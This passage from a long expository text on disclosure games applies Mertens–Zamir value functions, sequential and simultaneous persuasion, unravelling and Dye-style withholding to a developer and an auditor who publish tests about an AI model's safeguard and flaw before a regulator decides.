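When the belief in the flaw is held at 0.4, the smaller of $u$ and $v$ depends on the belief in the safeguard, $p_1$. It is −1 when $p_1$ is below 0.4, 0 at 0.4, and $1-0.4/p_1$ above 0.4. The curve bends downwards above 0.4, and no line joining two points on the graph passes above it there, so the developer's best payoff at $p_1 = 0.5$ is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. The auditor's calculation gives the same number, as the definition requires.

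If only the auditor can test, $v$ is the convexification of $u$, and if only the developer can, it is the concavification, as in the earlier one-party constructions.

### When each party discloses

Each party compares $u$ with $v$ to decide whether to run a test. The developer stays silent when $u$ is at least $v$, because it would be content for disclosure to stop there. When $u$ is below $v$, stopping would leave the developer with less than it can secure, so it runs a test. It chooses a test that keeps the average of $v$ unchanged and leads to beliefs where $u$ is at least $v$, whatever the result. The auditor follows the same rule with the inequalities reversed.

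| At the current beliefs | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| $u>v$ | Stays silent | Discloses, to reach beliefs where $u\le v$ |
| $u<v$ | Discloses, to reach beliefs where $u\ge v$ | Stays silent |
| $u=v$ | Stays silent | Stays silent |

Under these strategies, disclosure can stop only where $u$ and $v$ are equal. In the example, $u$ starts at 1 and $v$ at 0.2, so the developer waits and the auditor tests. Both values are 0 after a flag and 1 after a clean result.

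A test of the kind each party needs always exists when $v$ is a Mertens–Zamir function. Laraki and Renault (2017), in *Acyclic Gambling Games*, study a wider family of games and describe the conditions on $v$ in plain words. Not moving is always safe, and if the opponent stays put, each player can reach a position where the current payoff is at least as good for it as $v$, without losing any of $v$ on the way.

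Silence is safe because $v$ is concave in the developer's belief and convex in the auditor's, so a test by the auditor can't lower the average of $v$ and a test by the developer can't raise it. Even the best test a party could run adds nothing to $v$, because $v$ already includes the gain from that test. The developer still runs the test because $v$ is what it can secure by acting, whereas it would get $u$ if disclosure stopped now.

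### Why each party can guarantee the value

Suppose the developer follows its strategy and the auditor uses any strategy. The developer chooses tests that leave the expected value of $v$ unchanged, while the auditor's tests can raise it but not lower it. So however long the exchange lasts, the expected value of $v$ at the final beliefs is at least its starting value.

Disclosure stops only when both parties are silent, and the developer is silent only where $u$ is at least $v$, so its payoff at the final beliefs is at least $v$ at those beliefs. Its expected payoff is therefore at least $v$ at the initial beliefs. If disclosure never stops, the beliefs still approach a limit, and because $u$ and $v$ are continuous, $u$ is at least $v$ there too.

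By the same argument with the signs reversed, the auditor can keep the developer's expected payoff from exceeding $v$. Since the developer can also guarantee itself $v$, the value of the game is $v$, and this is the developer's expected payoff in every equilibrium.

This guarantee holds even if the opponent plays badly. In the example, the developer's expected payoff rose from 0.2 to 0.4 when the auditor replaced its best test with a perfect one. The strategies are also simple to follow because they depend only on the current beliefs, so neither party needs to track the round number or who published what.

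The proof also shows why simultaneous and alternating rounds have the same value. The order of moves doesn't matter as long as a party always gets another turn after its opponent discloses something. A known deadline removes that guarantee, because no one can reply to the last move.

### Why one round can be enough

Koessler and colleagues show that, with unrestricted tests, there is an equilibrium with at most one disclosure. If $u$ is below $v$ at the starting beliefs, the developer discloses once and then both parties stay silent. If $u$ is above $v$, the auditor discloses once instead. If the two are equal, neither party discloses anything.

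This is because a party never has to go further than the point where it becomes content to stop. Suppose $u$ is below $v$, so that the developer has to act. It needs a test that leads only to beliefs where $u$ is at least $v$. Because the payoffs vary continuously, there are beliefs where the two are equal, and since every test is available, the developer can choose one that leads only to those. The auditor is also content to stop there, so it has no reason to reply.

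If the tests are coarser, a party may be unable to produce exactly those beliefs. It then moves beliefs too far, the opponent has to respond, and the number of rounds may have no upper limit.

Other equilibria can spread the same disclosure over more rounds. In the two-claim example, the auditor could start with a weaker test that moves the belief in the flaw from 0.4 to either 0.3 or 0.5. It would stop at 0.5, but at 0.3 it would run a second test that moves the belief to either 0 or 0.5. The belief still ends at 0.5 with probability 0.8 and at 0 with probability 0.2, so the decision-maker learns nothing more from the extra round.

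In this model, an audit can be expected to end after one published test even though both parties have unlimited time and their tests are free and perfect. The developer in the example never publishes anything about the safeguard, and in 80 per cent of cases the auditor leaves the chance of the flaw at 50 per cent.

The threat of a reply can also prevent disclosure altogether. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with two lobbyists who want a journalist's attention. Each can publish everything about their own case or nothing. The first lobbyist wins if exactly one of them has published by the end, and the second wins if both or neither have.

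At the start, neither lobbyist has published and the second is winning. If the first published, it would go ahead, but the second would then publish and win again. The first would publish if the second couldn't reply. Because the second can reply, the first gains nothing by publishing, and both can stay silent from the start. At the starting beliefs, $u$ and $v$ are both 0. If only the first lobbyist published, $u$ would rise to 1, but $v$ would stay at 0 because the second could still reply.

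### When the function exists

The theorem is useful only if many games have a Mertens–Zamir function. Koessler and colleagues prove that one exists when the developer's payoff varies continuously with beliefs and the available tests meet three conditions. First, a party can always choose an empty test. Second, a single test can achieve anything that two in a row could. Third, a small change in the starting belief does not cause a large change in what a party's tests can achieve, in a sense the paper defines precisely.

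All three conditions hold if every test is available. They also hold if a party can run tests from a fixed list as often as it likes, provided that the list includes an empty test and that anything the party can approach by repeating tests endlessly counts as available. If tests can lead to only finitely many beliefs, the last condition holds automatically. Laraki and Renault had already shown that a game can have at most one continuous function of this kind.

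The existence proof uses a slightly different game, in which both parties move at once and there is a small chance after every round that the exchange ends and the decision-maker acts. This game has a value at every pair of beliefs, and those values approach the Mertens–Zamir function as the chance of interruption shrinks to zero. A regulator therefore doesn't have to wait forever for the model to be useful. If it might lose patience at any moment but is unlikely to do so in any particular round, the payoffs are close to those of the game with no deadline.

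The payoff in the two-claim example jumps when one claim overtakes the other, so the example relies on the extension to payoffs with jumps. One condition of that extension is that the set of beliefs where $u \ge v$ and the set where $u \le v$ each include their own boundary. The example meets this condition because the coin toss makes $u$ and $v$ both 0 at a tie.

### Origins in repeated games

Mertens and Zamir (1971), in *The value of two-person zero-sum repeated games with lack of information*, studied Aumann and Maschler's repeated games when each player privately knows something the other doesn't. They proved that, under some conditions on what the players know, the game's value approaches a limit as the number of repetitions grows. They also gave two equations that only this limit satisfies.

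In their setting, $u$ is the value of a single round in which neither player uses its private knowledge. Koessler and colleagues replace $u$ with the developer's payoff from the decision-maker's choice, and their parties receive a payoff only once, at the end, instead of in every round.

The repeated game may have no value if it goes on forever. Neyman (2012), in *The Value of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, considers long games of uncertain length in which the players have different information about when play will end. He proves that, depending on that information, the value can be any number between the most one player can guarantee itself in the infinite game and the least to which the other can limit it. The disclosure game avoids this problem, probably because both parties see every test and its result, so they always know the current beliefs. In the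 repeated game, a player sees only the opponent's actions and has to guess the strategy behind them.

Splitting games, which Laraki introduced in 2001 and Oliu-Barton studied further in 2018, shifted the focus from actions to beliefs. The players choose splittings directly, everyone sees the resulting beliefs, and the payoff in each round is $u$ at the current beliefs. Laraki and Renault then replaced beliefs with more general positions that each player controls, such as a gambler's wealth in a casino.

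Nobody can take back a disclosure. One can measure the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "yes". This measure is largest at 0.5 and zero at certainty, and every informative test lowers it on average. The auditor's test in the example lowers it from 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.20. Play therefore can't cycle. Laraki and Renault prove that if disclosure is irreversible in this way for even one player, the value converges as the players become more patient.

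They also give a counterexample without it, in which one player chases the other around three points. Each can move back and forth between two of the points, but every attempt carries a small risk of falling into the third and staying there. For some sets of available moves, the value never settles. In *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information*, Ziliotto (2021) describes irreversibility as an informal idea that has emerged about which long games have a limit value. The paper proves that the value settles in another class of games with a move nobody can undo.

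*The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) shows that the Mertens–Zamir equations still determine the limit value of a repeated game if each player's private fact changes at random during play, independently of the other's. In that case, $u$ must be replaced by the limit value of a game in which the players reveal nothing about how their facts will behave in the long run. Koessler and colleagues assume that the properties stay fixed, so their analysis would need a similar change to cover a model that the developer keeps updating during an audit.

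### When the two properties are related

A safeguard and a reported flaw in the same model are usually related, because learning that the flaw is real tends to make people doubt the safeguard more. Koessler and colleagues can handle such correlations without a new theory by treating the properties as unrelated and adjusting the payoffs to compensate.

Suppose the safeguard works with probability 0.5 and the flaw is real with probability 0.4, as before, but the probability that both are true is only 0.1. If the two were independent, it would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Treating them as independent therefore doubles the probability of this case, so everyone's payoffs in it must be halved.

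| Case | Actual probability | Probability if unrelated | Multiply payoffs by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard works, flaw is real | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/2 |
| Safeguard works, flaw is not real | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4/3 |
| Safeguard fails, flaw is real | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3/2 |
| Safeguard fails, flaw is not real | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2/3 |

Each case then contributes as much to the expected payoffs as it did originally. The adjustment applies to the developer, the auditor and the decision-maker, and it keeps the developer and the auditor strictly opposed. The adjusted game has the same equilibria as the original, so the theorem and the strategies still apply.

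The alternative, which specialists in repeated games have used, is to define concavification and convexification for joint beliefs about both properties. According to *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information* (2014), the limit value of a repeated game with correlated private facts is the only solution of the Mertens–Zamir equations written for joint beliefs. *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information* (2014) gives a step-by-step way to construct optimal strategies for correlated facts in games of a given length, whereas earlier work by Heuer gave strategies that become optimal only as the game grows long.

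When the two properties are correlated, each party can shift the belief about the other's property. With the probabilities in the table, a perfect test showing that the safeguard works would lower the belief in the flaw from 0.4 to 0.2, and one showing that it fails would raise it to 0.6. The developer can therefore reveal something about the flaw without the auditor's help, though it can't settle whether the flaw exists. If the correlation were perfect, a test of one property would also settle the other, as in the case where both parties can test the same property.

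## Do unlimited rounds reveal more than a fixed number of turns?

In the two-claim example, unlimited rounds reveal less. Koessler and colleagues compare them with three shorter formats. In one, both parties publish one test each at the same time. In the other two, the parties take one turn each, and whichever goes last, the auditor or the developer, sees the other's result before choosing its own test. The decision-maker never does better with unlimited rounds than in these formats, and usually does worse.

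Suppose everyone initially gives the developer's safeguard claim a probability of 0.25 and the auditor's flaw claim a probability of 0.2. The rules and payoffs stay the same, with the developer getting 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

| Format | Decision-maker's payoff | With 0.25 and 0.2 | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on rounds | $p_1$ | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| One simultaneous round | $p_1+p_2/3$ | 0.317 | 0.2 |
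| One turn each, auditor last | $p_2+p_1/2$ | 0.325 | −0.375 |
| One turn each, developer last | $p_1+p_2/2$ | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Full revelation | $p_1+p_2-p_1p_2$ | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The belief in the developer's claim, $p_1$, starts higher than the belief in the auditor's claim, $p_2$. The formulas for the one-turn orders hold when both beliefs are below about 0.29 and neither is more than twice the other.

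### How a last turn changes the incentives

In the long game, the auditor only tries to draw level at 0.25, because the developer could answer any attempt to pull ahead.

If the developer has the last turn, drawing level is useless to the auditor. The developer would answer with a weak test that lifts its own claim to 0.26 with probability 0.96 and refutes it otherwise. The auditor could not reply, so the developer would nearly always win. The auditor therefore needs a lead that is hard to overtake. A test that aims to lift the belief in the flaw to $q$ succeeds with probability $0.2/q$, and the developer then overtakes with probability $0.25/q$. The auditor's chance of winning is

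$$\frac{0.2}{q}\left(1-\frac{0.25}{q}\right)$$

The auditor's chance of winning is largest at $q=0.5$, twice the developer's starting belief, where it equals 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the auditor aims for only $q=0.4$, the developer catches up too often, and the auditor's chance falls to about 0.19. A perfect test refutes the flaw claim too often, so the auditor's chance is only 0.175, even when a tie counts as half a win.

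The decision-maker benefits from the auditor's bolder test. With probability 0.4 it can back a claim that has a 0.5 chance of being true, and otherwise it backs the safeguard claim, which has a 0.25 chance, so its payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35. The developer's reply adds almost nothing, since it only puts the safeguard claim slightly ahead or refutes it.

In the one-turn orders, the last party does better with a lead of 0.001 than with a lead of 0.01, and better still with 0.0001, so it has no best reply. These orders therefore have only approximate equilibria. For any margin, however small, there are strategies where neither party could gain more than that margin by switching. The table gives the payoffs that these strategies approach as the margin shrinks.

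In the simultaneous round, neither party can react to the other, but each must be unpredictable. If the auditor always aimed for the same belief, the developer could aim just above it. In equilibrium, the developer's test spreads the belief in the safeguard evenly between 0 and 0.5. The auditor's test refutes the flaw claim with probability 0.2 and otherwise spreads the belief in that claim evenly over the same range. The larger of two such beliefs averages 1/3, so the decision-maker's expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.317. The parties expect the same payoffs as in the long game, although the decision-maker learns more.

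### Why the party that is ahead should go last

If the auditor goes last instead, the developer aims for 0.4, which is twice the auditor's starting belief. It reaches that target with probability 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. The decision-maker's payoff is 0.625 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.325.

In both orders, the decision-maker gets the last party's starting belief plus half of the first party's, so it does better when the party with the likelier claim goes last. That party is harder to beat, so the party that goes first has to take a bigger risk to stay ahead of it.

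The order matters more when the claims are further apart. Suppose the developer's claim starts at 0.45 and the auditor's at 0.2. If the developer goes first, it stays silent because it is already more than twice as credible as the auditor. The auditor then tries to become slightly more credible than the developer, and the decision-maker gets 0.45, the same as with no disclosure. If the auditor goes first, it runs a perfect test and the decision-maker gets 0.56, the same as under full revelation. If both disclose simultaneously, the decision-maker gets 0.517.

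The auditor runs a perfect test in that case because the developer can at most match a confirmed claim. Such a test is worthwhile for the first party when the starting belief in the last party's claim is above $(2-\sqrt2)/2$, or about 0.293. In the earlier version of the example, the claims start at 0.5 and 0.4, both above this level. Either one-turn order therefore gives the decision-maker 0.7, its payoff under full revelation, compared with 0.633 in a simultaneous round and 0.5 in the long game. Some evidence may still go unpublished. If the auditor goes first and refutes its own claim, the decision-maker never learns whether the safeguard works, but it would have backed the safeguard claim anyway because only that claim could still be true.

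A regulator would face two difficulties in using this result. First, the parties care a great deal about the order of turns. With starting beliefs of 0.25 and 0.2, the developer's payoff is 0.6 if it goes last and −0.375 if the auditor goes last, and the more informative order favours the party that is already ahead. Second, the regulator has to refuse evidence after the last turn. Once the developer is slightly ahead, the auditor will want to run another test, and at that point looking at the result can only help the regulator. If the parties expect the regulator to accept the extra test, they will play as they would in the long game. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that their comparison matters most when the decision-maker can commit to a format or when someone regulates it.

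A decision-maker might also commit in advance to how it will act on the results. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study parties that each privately observe a different part of the facts and disclose simultaneously. They find that this commitment fundamentally changes the game, compared with choosing the best action after disclosure.

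### Where the long game's value lies

For other payoffs, unlimited rounds need not be the least informative format, but the developer's payoff always lies between its payoffs in the two one-turn orders:

$$\operatorname{cav}_{p_1}\operatorname{vex}_{p_2}u\;\le\; v\;\le\;\operatorname{vex}_{p_2}\operatorname{cav}_{p_1}u$$

The left side of the inequality corresponds to the auditor going last. The auditor convexifies $u$ on its turn, and the developer, expecting this, concavifies the result. The right side corresponds to the developer going last. In the example, the inequality is −0.375 ≤ 0.2 ≤ 0.6. The value of the simultaneous round also lies between these bounds, but it can differ from $v$.

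The left-hand inequality follows from the definition of the Mertens–Zamir function. Since $v$ is the convexification of the larger of $u$ and $v$, it is at least as large as the convexification of $u$. It is also concave in the developer's belief, so it is at least as large as the concavification of that convexification. The right-hand inequality follows in the same way, with the roles reversed.

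Adding turns to a fixed schedule does not make the developer's payoff converge to 0.2, its value in the long game. Koessler and colleagues note that the value depends only on who moves last. If the auditor opens, the developer replies and the auditor closes, the opening turn gains the auditor nothing, because $\operatorname{cav}\operatorname{vex}u$ is already convex in the auditor's belief. So the developer's payoff is −0.375 with ten alternating turns that end with the auditor, and an eleventh turn for the developer raises it to 0.6. A schedule can approximate the long game only if its end is unpredictable, as when the regulator might lose patience after any round.

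The outcome of the long game can also equal one of the bounds. In the example of the two lobbyists, the first wins if exactly one of them has published, and the second wins otherwise. Whichever lobbyist goes last wins, the first by doing the opposite of what the second did and the second by copying the first. In a simultaneous round, each wins half the time. With unlimited rounds, the second always wins, just as it does when it goes last.

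When the two bounds are equal, the order and number of turns don't affect the parties' payoffs, because either party can secure the same payoff even if it has only one turn and goes first. Koessler and colleagues conclude that the decision-maker then learns the same under every format, but equal payoffs don't guarantee this. In the earlier example where the decision-maker tosses a coin at a belief of 0.5, stopping at that belief gives both parties the same payoffs as full revelation, although the decision-maker learns much less.

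A deadline can matter even more when the parties' interests partly coincide. In another of Koessler and colleagues' examples, each party gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both disclose. If only one discloses, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With any fixed number of rounds, both disclose. In the last round, each does better by disclosing, whether or not the other does, so neither has a reason to hold back earlier. Without a deadline, both can stay silent forever, because each expects the other to retaliate if it discloses. An auditor and a developer that share some interests could likewise both stay silent.

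### Why a shared property gives different answers

In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) reach almost the opposite conclusion about turn-taking. In their model, any number of parties, with any preferences, test the same property in a fixed order. They find that taking turns never reveals more than a simultaneous round, except under unusual preferences that involve exact ties. If the property has only two possible values, the simultaneous round reveals at least as much as taking turns.

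When the decision-maker has finitely many options, the proof has to check only two kinds of belief, certainty and the points where the decision-maker's best choice changes. In a simultaneous round, disclosure can end at one of these beliefs only if no party would gain from any further test. When parties take turns, a party may skip a test it would otherwise want because a later party would follow it with another, so more questions can stay unresolved.

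Li and Norman give an example with two parties whose interests are not strictly opposed. If only the first party discloses and the starting belief is 0.75, it moves the belief to 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. If a second party then discloses last, it would split any belief between 0 and 2/3 into those two values. The first party can no longer stop at 0.5, so it moves the belief to 2/3 or 1 instead, and the chance of certainty drops from 0.5 to 0.25. If the second party goes first, the outcome is full revelation. In general, Li and Norman show that adding a party at the start cannot make the outcome less informative, but adding one later can.

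Li and Norman also find little value in rebuttals. Their motivating case is the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which the two sides' economists analysed the same data and published replies to each other. In the model, giving a party an extra turn before its last one doesn't change the set of beliefs at which disclosure can stop. An extra turn at the very start can still help, because the opening party chooses among those beliefs, but only if the property has more than two possible values. Li and Norman conclude that strategy alone does not justify the many rounds of argument seen in courts. They suggest that limits on what one argument can convey, or differences in what the parties know, may justify them.

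These differences between formats mostly disappear when the developer and auditor are strictly opposed. Li and Norman prove that every equilibrium reveals everything, whatever order the parties move in, if at least one party strictly prefers full revelation to stopping at each uncertain belief on the short list. In the example with a restriction threshold, the only such belief is 0.5, where the developer prefers full revelation to certain restriction. If ties favored the developer, the auditor would prefer full revelation instead. When the parties are strictly opposed, the condition can fail only at a belief where both are exactly indifferent between full revelation and stopping.

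These results differ from the two-claim example because each party can produce the other's evidence. With a shared property, either party can add to any result, so the first can publish at once whatever a later one would have added. Accordingly, there is always an equilibrium in which at most one party discloses anything, as Wu (2023) proves in *Sequential Bayesian persuasion*. When two parties are strictly opposed, full revelation is also always an equilibrium. With separate claims and one turn each, both parties may disclose. The auditor raises its claim to 0.5, and the developer then tries to overtake it, because the auditor cannot run the developer's test in advance. The long game also has an equilibrium in which only one party discloses, but that is because neither party dares to pull ahead.

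It also matters how the tests are related. In Li and Norman's model, a party in the simultaneous round can design its test around every result the other party's test might give. When the parties' claims are separate and unrelated, a party in that round must choose its test without knowing the other's result, and can respond to that result only on a later turn. Even when the claims concern the same property, Li and Norman find cases where taking turns reveals more than a simultaneous round, if the tests must be independent or the parties may randomise.

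Unlimited time does not by itself suppress evidence about a shared property. In *Collective Sampling* (Zhou 2023), evidence about one fact accumulates in public, at a cost to the disclosing parties, until all of those parties agree to stop. More is revealed when there are more parties or when their interests differ more. A party that expects to lose can keep the process going. The developer in the two-claim example can do this only with evidence about its own claim.

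### Repeated decisions and changing facts

A deadline has a different effect when the decision-maker acts after every round instead of once at the end. *Dynamic Competitive Persuasion* (Whitmeyer, 2018) studies two sellers who each publish a test in every round. A new customer then sees all the results so far and buys from the seller with the better prospects. A bad result drives away future customers as well as the current one, so the sellers are more cautious when more rounds remain.

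With starting beliefs of 0.25 and 0.2 and no discounting of later sales, Whitmeyer's equilibrium gives the first of $T$ customers an expected payoff of

$$0.25+\frac{0.2}{2\sqrt{T}+1}$$

The payoff is 0.317 for a single round, 0.29 for four and 0.26 for a hundred. It approaches 0.25, the payoff in the long game, as the number of rounds $T$ grows. The chance that the trailing seller overtakes in the next round stays at 0.4 throughout.

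Whitmeyer concludes that longer horizons make customers worse off. That holds for customers who start from the same beliefs, but later customers also have the earlier results. With two rounds, the formulas give the first customer 0.302 and the second 0.351, averaging more than the 0.317 a lone customer would get. A regulator that reviews a model repeatedly may therefore see weaker tests at each review and still end up better informed.

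*Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) describes a setting in which the fact keeps changing and the parties control only how often they report it. In an audit, this would mean that the AI model switches between safe and unsafe, and the decision-maker assumes it is safe unless the reports are worth following. This default favours the developer, which commits to its reporting rates before the auditor responds. All reports are true, but the decision-maker follows them only if the auditor reports enough of the safe periods.

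A few reports from the developer would backfire, because they would cover some of the safe periods that the auditor has to report and free the auditor's budget for more alarms. The developer therefore either stays silent or uses its whole budget. Suppose the model becomes unsafe at a rate of once a month and safe again at a rate of twice a month, and each party's reporting rates in the two states can total at most four a month. By Gundogan and Bastopcu's formulas, the developer then uses its whole budget, and a decision-maker that cares equally about both kinds of error is right about 81 per cent of the time. If the developer's budget were below 1.2 a month, the developer would stay silent and the decision-maker would be right 67 per cent of the time, no more often than if it ignored all reports.

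### Decision-makers who do not update perfectly

All of these comparisons assume that the decision-maker follows Bayes' rule, so the order of results does not matter once they are known. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) drops that assumption for a single discloser. A biased decision-maker can reach different beliefs after different sequences of results, even when Bayes' rule would give the same belief after each. The discloser can then gain by spreading its evidence over several rounds, which would gain it nothing if the decision-maker followed Bayes' rule.

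Moving first can also be better than moving last. Earlier work by Schwartzstein and Sunderam on competing explanations suggested that the last party has the advantage, but *Causal Persuasion* (2026) finds that the first party can have it when parties compete over which account of cause and effect an audience accepts. In one example, a business school and an employer both try to shape what an employee believes, and the school can get its preferred account accepted only if it moves first. The first party also persuades more easily and may make the audience less likely to accept later accounts. A regulator still forming its view of how a safeguard works might therefore be swayed most by whoever explains it first, even if the other side speaks last.

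## What does silence reveal when the developer already knows the answer?

In the games so far, nobody knew a test's result before running it. If a developer has already tested its model and doesn't publish the result, what the decision-maker can infer depends on whether the developer might have an innocent reason for withholding it.

Suppose the uncertain property is a safeguard's quality, meaning the share of misuse attempts it blocks. All values between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start, so the decision-maker's first estimate is 0.5. The developer knows the quality and can publish proof of it or stay silent. The developer's payoff is the decision-maker's final estimate.

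### Unravelling

A simple case has only five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If developers stayed silent whatever they knew, the decision-maker would estimate 0.5. A developer with a perfect safeguard would rather publish and get an estimate of 1. Once it does, silence means one of the other four values, which average 0.375. A developer at 0.75 now has a reason to publish too, and the estimate after silence drops to 0.25. Then a developer at 0.5 publishes, which lowers the estimate to 0.125, and finally a developer at 0.25 publishes. Only a developer whose safeguard blocks nothing stays silent, so silence reveals that the value is 0.

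Economists call this process unravelling and trace it to Sanford Grossman and to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If a developer says its safeguard blocks "at least 60 per cent" of attempts, the decision-maker should conclude that it blocks exactly 60 per cent, because a developer with a better result would have named a higher figure.

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) separates two claims in this argument. Full disclosure is an equilibrium because developers gain nothing by concealing when the decision-maker assumes the worst about anyone who does. It is the only equilibrium because, in any group of developers that stay silent together, at least one would do strictly better by publishing.

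In the earlier example with a restriction threshold of 0.5, developers of safe models do not always have a reason to publish. Suppose the decision-maker initially puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 0.3. If developers never publish, the decision-maker restricts no models, so the developer of a safe model gains nothing by proving that it is safe. Developers can therefore all stay silent, and their silence reveals nothing. If the initial probability is 0.6, silence would lead to restriction, so developers of safe models publish and the decision-maker can infer that a silent developer's model is dangerous.

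Knowing the answer in advance can hurt the developer. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of being dangerous. An uninformed developer could use a slanted test to avoid restriction with a probability of nearly 0.8. Among 1,000 such models, 600 are dangerous, and the test exposes about 200 of them while passing the other 400 along with the 400 safe ones. An informed developer can't get the same result by choosing what to publish, because no developer with a dangerous model would volunteer to be among the 200 exposed. The informed developer therefore avoids restriction only if its model is safe, which has a probability of 0.4.

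### What the argument needs

The evidence has to be verifiable. If developers could fabricate a good result, publishing one would prove nothing, and silence would no longer distinguish bad models from good ones.

Full revelation also requires that developers can publish without loss. Suppose publishing lowers the developer's payoff by 0.1, perhaps because the details of a safeguard help attackers. If developers withhold every result below some threshold $t$, the average withheld quality is $t/2$. A developer at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so $t-0.1=t/2$, and the threshold is 0.2. In general, the threshold is twice that loss.

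Penalties for concealment, by contrast, encourage disclosure. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. In their model, disclosure depends on its net cost, which is the cost of publishing minus the expected cost of being caught hiding something.

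Finally, the decision-maker has to know that the evidence exists and draw the right conclusion when it doesn't appear. In an audit, it is often doubtful that the decision-maker knows the evidence exists.

### When the developer may have nothing to show

In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, the developer has evidence it can show only some of the time, and it cannot prove when it has none. A test may have failed for technical reasons, or a secrecy rule may forbid the developer to publish the result. Let $q$ be the probability that the developer has nothing it can show, and assume that $q$ does not depend on the safeguard's quality.

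Suppose a developer with evidence publishes results above a threshold $t$ and withholds those below it. Silence then has two possible explanations. With probability $q$ the developer has no evidence, and the expected quality is 0.5. With probability $(1-q)t$ it has evidence but is hiding it, and the expected quality is $t/2$. The decision-maker's estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two:

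$$\frac{q\cdot\frac12+(1-q)\,t\cdot\frac t2}{q+(1-q)\,t}$$

A developer whose result is exactly $t$ must be indifferent between publishing, which gives it $t$, and staying silent, which gives it this estimate. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

$$(1-q)\,t^2+2qt-q=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{\sqrt q}{1+\sqrt q}$$

The probability of silence, $q+(1-q)t$, then simplifies to $\sqrt q$.

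| Chance of having no evidence | Developer withholds results below | Chance of silence | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 29% |

Even if few developers lack evidence, many others can hide bad results by staying silent. If only one developer in 100 has nothing to show, ten in 100 stay silent, and nine of those ten are hiding a bad result. The decision-maker knows this and estimates the quality of all ten at 0.09. When the share with nothing to show, $q$, is 0.1, the estimate for every silent developer is 0.24, although average quality is 0.5 among those without evidence and 0.12 among those hiding a result. In total, the developers without evidence lose as much from this shared estimate as those hiding results gain.

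Kartik and colleagues show that the decision-maker is as sceptical here as it can reasonably be. The estimate after silence would be higher if developers withheld more or fewer results than they do at the equilibrium threshold. When $q$ is 0.1, for example, the estimate would be 0.5 whether they withheld everything or nothing.

Unlimited rounds help in this model if a developer without evidence can try again. Suppose each attempt at a test has an even chance of producing nothing usable. After one attempt, the threshold is 0.41. After four independent attempts, the chance of still having nothing is 0.0625, and the threshold drops to 0.2. But if a permanent obstacle prevents the developer from getting evidence, more rounds don't make the excuse of having none any less credible.

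### When the auditor has the same evidence

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the issue and what the parties want, competition may be unnecessary, because one informed party can be enough. If the decision-maker lacks those advantages, competition isn't generally enough, though it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

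Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for this result is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A developer and auditor with opposed interests meet this condition if both know the quality. A naive decision-maker treats silence as no news and keeps its estimate at 0.5. If the true quality is 0.8, the developer publishes it, and if it is 0.15, the auditor does. The decision-maker can therefore believe whatever the parties prove without interpreting silence. Vaccari (2023) notes that this reliance requires the parties to have too much to lose by misreporting.

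An auditor who sometimes has no evidence can fill only part of the gap. Dye's calculation extends to this case. Let $r$ be the probability that the auditor has nothing to show, independently of whether the developer does, and let $s$ be the decision-maker's estimate when both are silent. The developer publishes any result above $s$, and the auditor publishes any result below it. Both are silent only if the result is above $s$ and the developer lacks evidence, or below $s$ and the auditor lacks it. Requiring $s$ to equal the average quality across those cases gives

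$$s=\frac{\sqrt q}{\sqrt q+\sqrt r}$$

and the chance that nobody publishes is $\sqrt{qr}$. With $r=1$, which means no auditor, both formulas reduce to the earlier ones. The table keeps the developer's chance of having no evidence at 0.1.

| Auditor's chance of having no evidence | Developer withholds results below | Chance that nobody publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no auditor) | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
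| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The developer hides more when the auditor is well informed, because silence looks less suspicious when the auditor would probably have published anything bad. The decision-maker still learns more overall, since in the last row the auditor publishes nine in ten of the results the developer hides. This gain depends on the developer and the auditor lacking evidence for unrelated reasons. If both lack it because no adequate test exists, the auditor doesn't help.

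### When the auditor has different evidence

An auditor may instead run its own tests on the same question, with errors unrelated to the developer's. Kartik and colleagues analyse this case. In their model, the parties care about the probability that some claim is true, and each may hold one piece of evidence about it. We can apply this here by reading "quality" as the probability that the AI system is safe, given the developer's own results.

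When publishing and concealing are both free, the auditor's presence doesn't change what the developer publishes. The developer does best by making the decision-maker's belief as favourable as possible before the auditor's evidence comes in, because a more favourable starting belief leads to a more favourable final belief, whatever the evidence is. With $q$ at 0.1, the developer withholds everything below 0.24 with or without an auditor. The decision-maker still benefits from the auditor's evidence.

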